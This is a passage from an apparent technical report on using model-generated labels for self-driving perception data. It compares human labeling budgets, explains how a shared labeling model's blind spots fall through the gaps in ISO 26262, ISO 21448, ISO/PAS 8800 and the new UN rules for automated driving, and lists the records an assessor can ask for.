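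A model's mistakes also take less work to fix once someone finds them. If a labeling model has drawn every box too narrow, the team can correct the model and run it again, whereas if people drew the boxes following a bad rule, other people might have to redo them by hand.

Human labelers can also miss many objects, as they did in KITTI's original labels. Before a team rejects auto-labeling for missing objects, it should measure how many its own labelers miss.

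These are good arguments for auto-labeling training data, but more data helps with a rare object only if the labeling model marks enough of the examples. If it misses nearly all of them, a network trained on its labels will learn to ignore those objects, however many recordings the team adds.

The arguments are much weaker for test data. A test needs far fewer recordings, and it won't reveal an error that its labels consistently repeat.

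### A budget that uses both

Suppose a team needs labels for a million pedestrians in its training set and 50,000 in its test set. Drawing a box takes 26 seconds, and pre-labeling makes the work three times faster. The table gives approximate hours of human work:

| Plan | Training set | Test set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything from scratch | 7,220 | 360 | 7,580 |
| Pre-label everything | 2,410 | 120 | 2,530 |
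| Pre-label the training set, label the test set from scratch | 2,410 | 360 | 2,770 |
| Auto-label the training set, label the test set from scratch | 0 | 360 | 360 |
| The same, but people also label hidden pedestrians in the training set | 530 | 360 | 890 |

Labeling the test set from scratch instead of pre-labeling everything adds 240 hours to the total labeling time, an increase of less than 10%. Saving that time is therefore a poor reason to use the labeling model's proposals in a safety test.

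The last plan assumes that the team uses maps to find streets with parked cars, and that one image in 20 from those streets shows a hidden pedestrian. To find 20,000 hidden pedestrians, people search 400,000 images for this one class at 3.5 seconds each, which takes about 390 hours. Drawing the boxes takes another 140 hours. The whole plan takes about a third as long as pre-labeling everything. Its labels for hidden pedestrians are also more complete if people find more than about half of them, because the reviewed labels in the running example cover only 47.5%.

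Real times will differ, especially for 3D boxes, but the calculation suggests that auto-labeling is better for training on objects the labeling model usually finds, and that human time is better used on test sets and on the groups the model usually misses. To identify those groups, the team also needs the reserved random share and a deliberate search for rarer groups.

### What the safety standards cover

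Three documents from ISO, the international standards body, are most relevant to these choices. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a detector that misclassifies objects. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI.

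#### Shared causes

ISO 26262's definition of a common-cause failure requires only a single event or root cause, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, so a labeling model that gives two channels the same blind spot seems to fit. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) has a clause on analyzing dependent failures and an annex that helps engineers identify them, but its scope excludes a system's "nominal performance". A network that reliably reproduces its incomplete labels has arguably not malfunctioned, so a team could finish the dependent-failure analysis without considering labels.

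ISO 21448 fits the problem better. Its process aims to find and reduce unknown hazards, but a model's blind spot can stay unknown if the test labels share it. The standard also calls for data for deriving acceptance criteria, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes. If a team takes its traffic statistics from auto-labeled drives, they will also leave out the people its model missed.

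Engineers who apply these standards usually look for other shared causes. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of two networks that fail because they use the same camera. *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from the open-source automotive software project Eclipse S-CORE, includes shared libraries, shared configuration data, and the same staff working on both elements. It has no entry for training data or labels, but its instructions include adding any missing cause, so a team could add "same labeling model".

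*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that engineers can diversify learned components by varying the kind of model or the training data. However, using different recordings isn't enough if the same model labeled them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also cautions that using different types of sensors can reduce, but not eliminate, shared causes of poor performance.

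#### Datasets and annotation

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most useful for labels. According to Hawkins's summary, it requires a team to analyze how weaknesses in its datasets could violate a safety requirement, find the root causes of those weaknesses, and specify countermeasures. A labeling model's blind spot could be one of those causes.

The standard also lists properties that a dataset should have, including completeness and independence. Abbaspour and colleagues explain independence as preventing information from leaking between datasets, as happens when neighboring video frames end up in both the training and test sets. Two datasets can meet this condition even if the same model labeled both.

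The published examples of dataset checks would also miss most omissions. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must have at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 are annotated. This check catches images with no labels, but it would pass an image with boxes around every car and none around a wheelchair user.

Hawkins's worked example is stricter. Its developers label road signs mostly by hand, train the labelers, and check a random sample of the boxes. People who had no part in development create the final test data. Using an outside team is a good safeguard against developers who favor their own model, but it doesn't make the labels independent if that team uses the same labeling model. Checking a sample of boxes also can't reveal signs that the labelers failed to box.

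The example requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 meters. This includes signs without labels, which the test can't count. To show that the detector meets the requirement, a team therefore also needs an estimate of how many signs the labels omit.

#### Whether the standards name model-assisted labels

The free parts of ISO 26262-9 and ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention model-assisted labels, though the full texts, which ISO sells, may. The table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), lists a clause on confidence in the tools used to develop AI models, and a labeling model could count as such a tool. But according to its scope statement, the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. An assessor can reasonably ask why a team trusts its labeling model, but shouldn't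 expect the document to provide a standard for judging the answer.

The introduction explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, so each project has to make its own argument for safety. The practitioners in *RE for AI in Practice* similarly recommend assessing risks early, so that labelers know which errors are tolerable and which are critical.

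New editions may be more specific. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 but lists two proposed replacements as abandoned, one of them in March. ISO is still working on a third edition of ISO 26262 and closed a round of comments on a working draft of Part 1 in March 2026. The safety company UL predicted in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would appear in 2027 and adapt the software requirements in Part 6 to machine learning.

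### New rules for automated driving

The UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their test environments are credible (UN News, 2026). They must also document a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor vehicles after deployment. The summary in *ADS* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, doesn't mention training or test labels.

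A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report. An assessor can therefore ask about labels, but probably has no fixed limit on missing labels to enforce. Monitoring could also provide evidence that doesn't depend on labels, since a collision can reveal a person whom both the labels and the car missed.

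More specific guidance may follow. A September 2025 UN agenda, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025), includes a proposal for guidance on assessing AI datasets for automated driving. Separately, the UN set up a group on AI in vehicles. According to the proposal for it, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. In January 2026, the group was still working on definitions and collecting use cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*.

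Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who has to judge whether a team's labels can support a safety claim should ask for these records and figures:

- The labeling model and version behind each label, and the labels that model learned from. The assessor can pick 20 labels at random and ask the team to trace each one back to human work.
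- Whether the reviewer saw proposals, at what point, and what she could change. "Human-verified" can mean that she only answered yes or no to each box.
- The addition rate for each type of object and condition, measured on objects that the labeling model actually missed, with the number of objects behind each rate.
- The results of blind relabeling, including the number of drives, the omissions found in each group, and the upper bound on each omission rate.
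- The number of objects that all channels missed on blind labels, by group, next to the number expected if their misses were independent. Separate miss rates for each channel can't show whether one channel catches what another misses.
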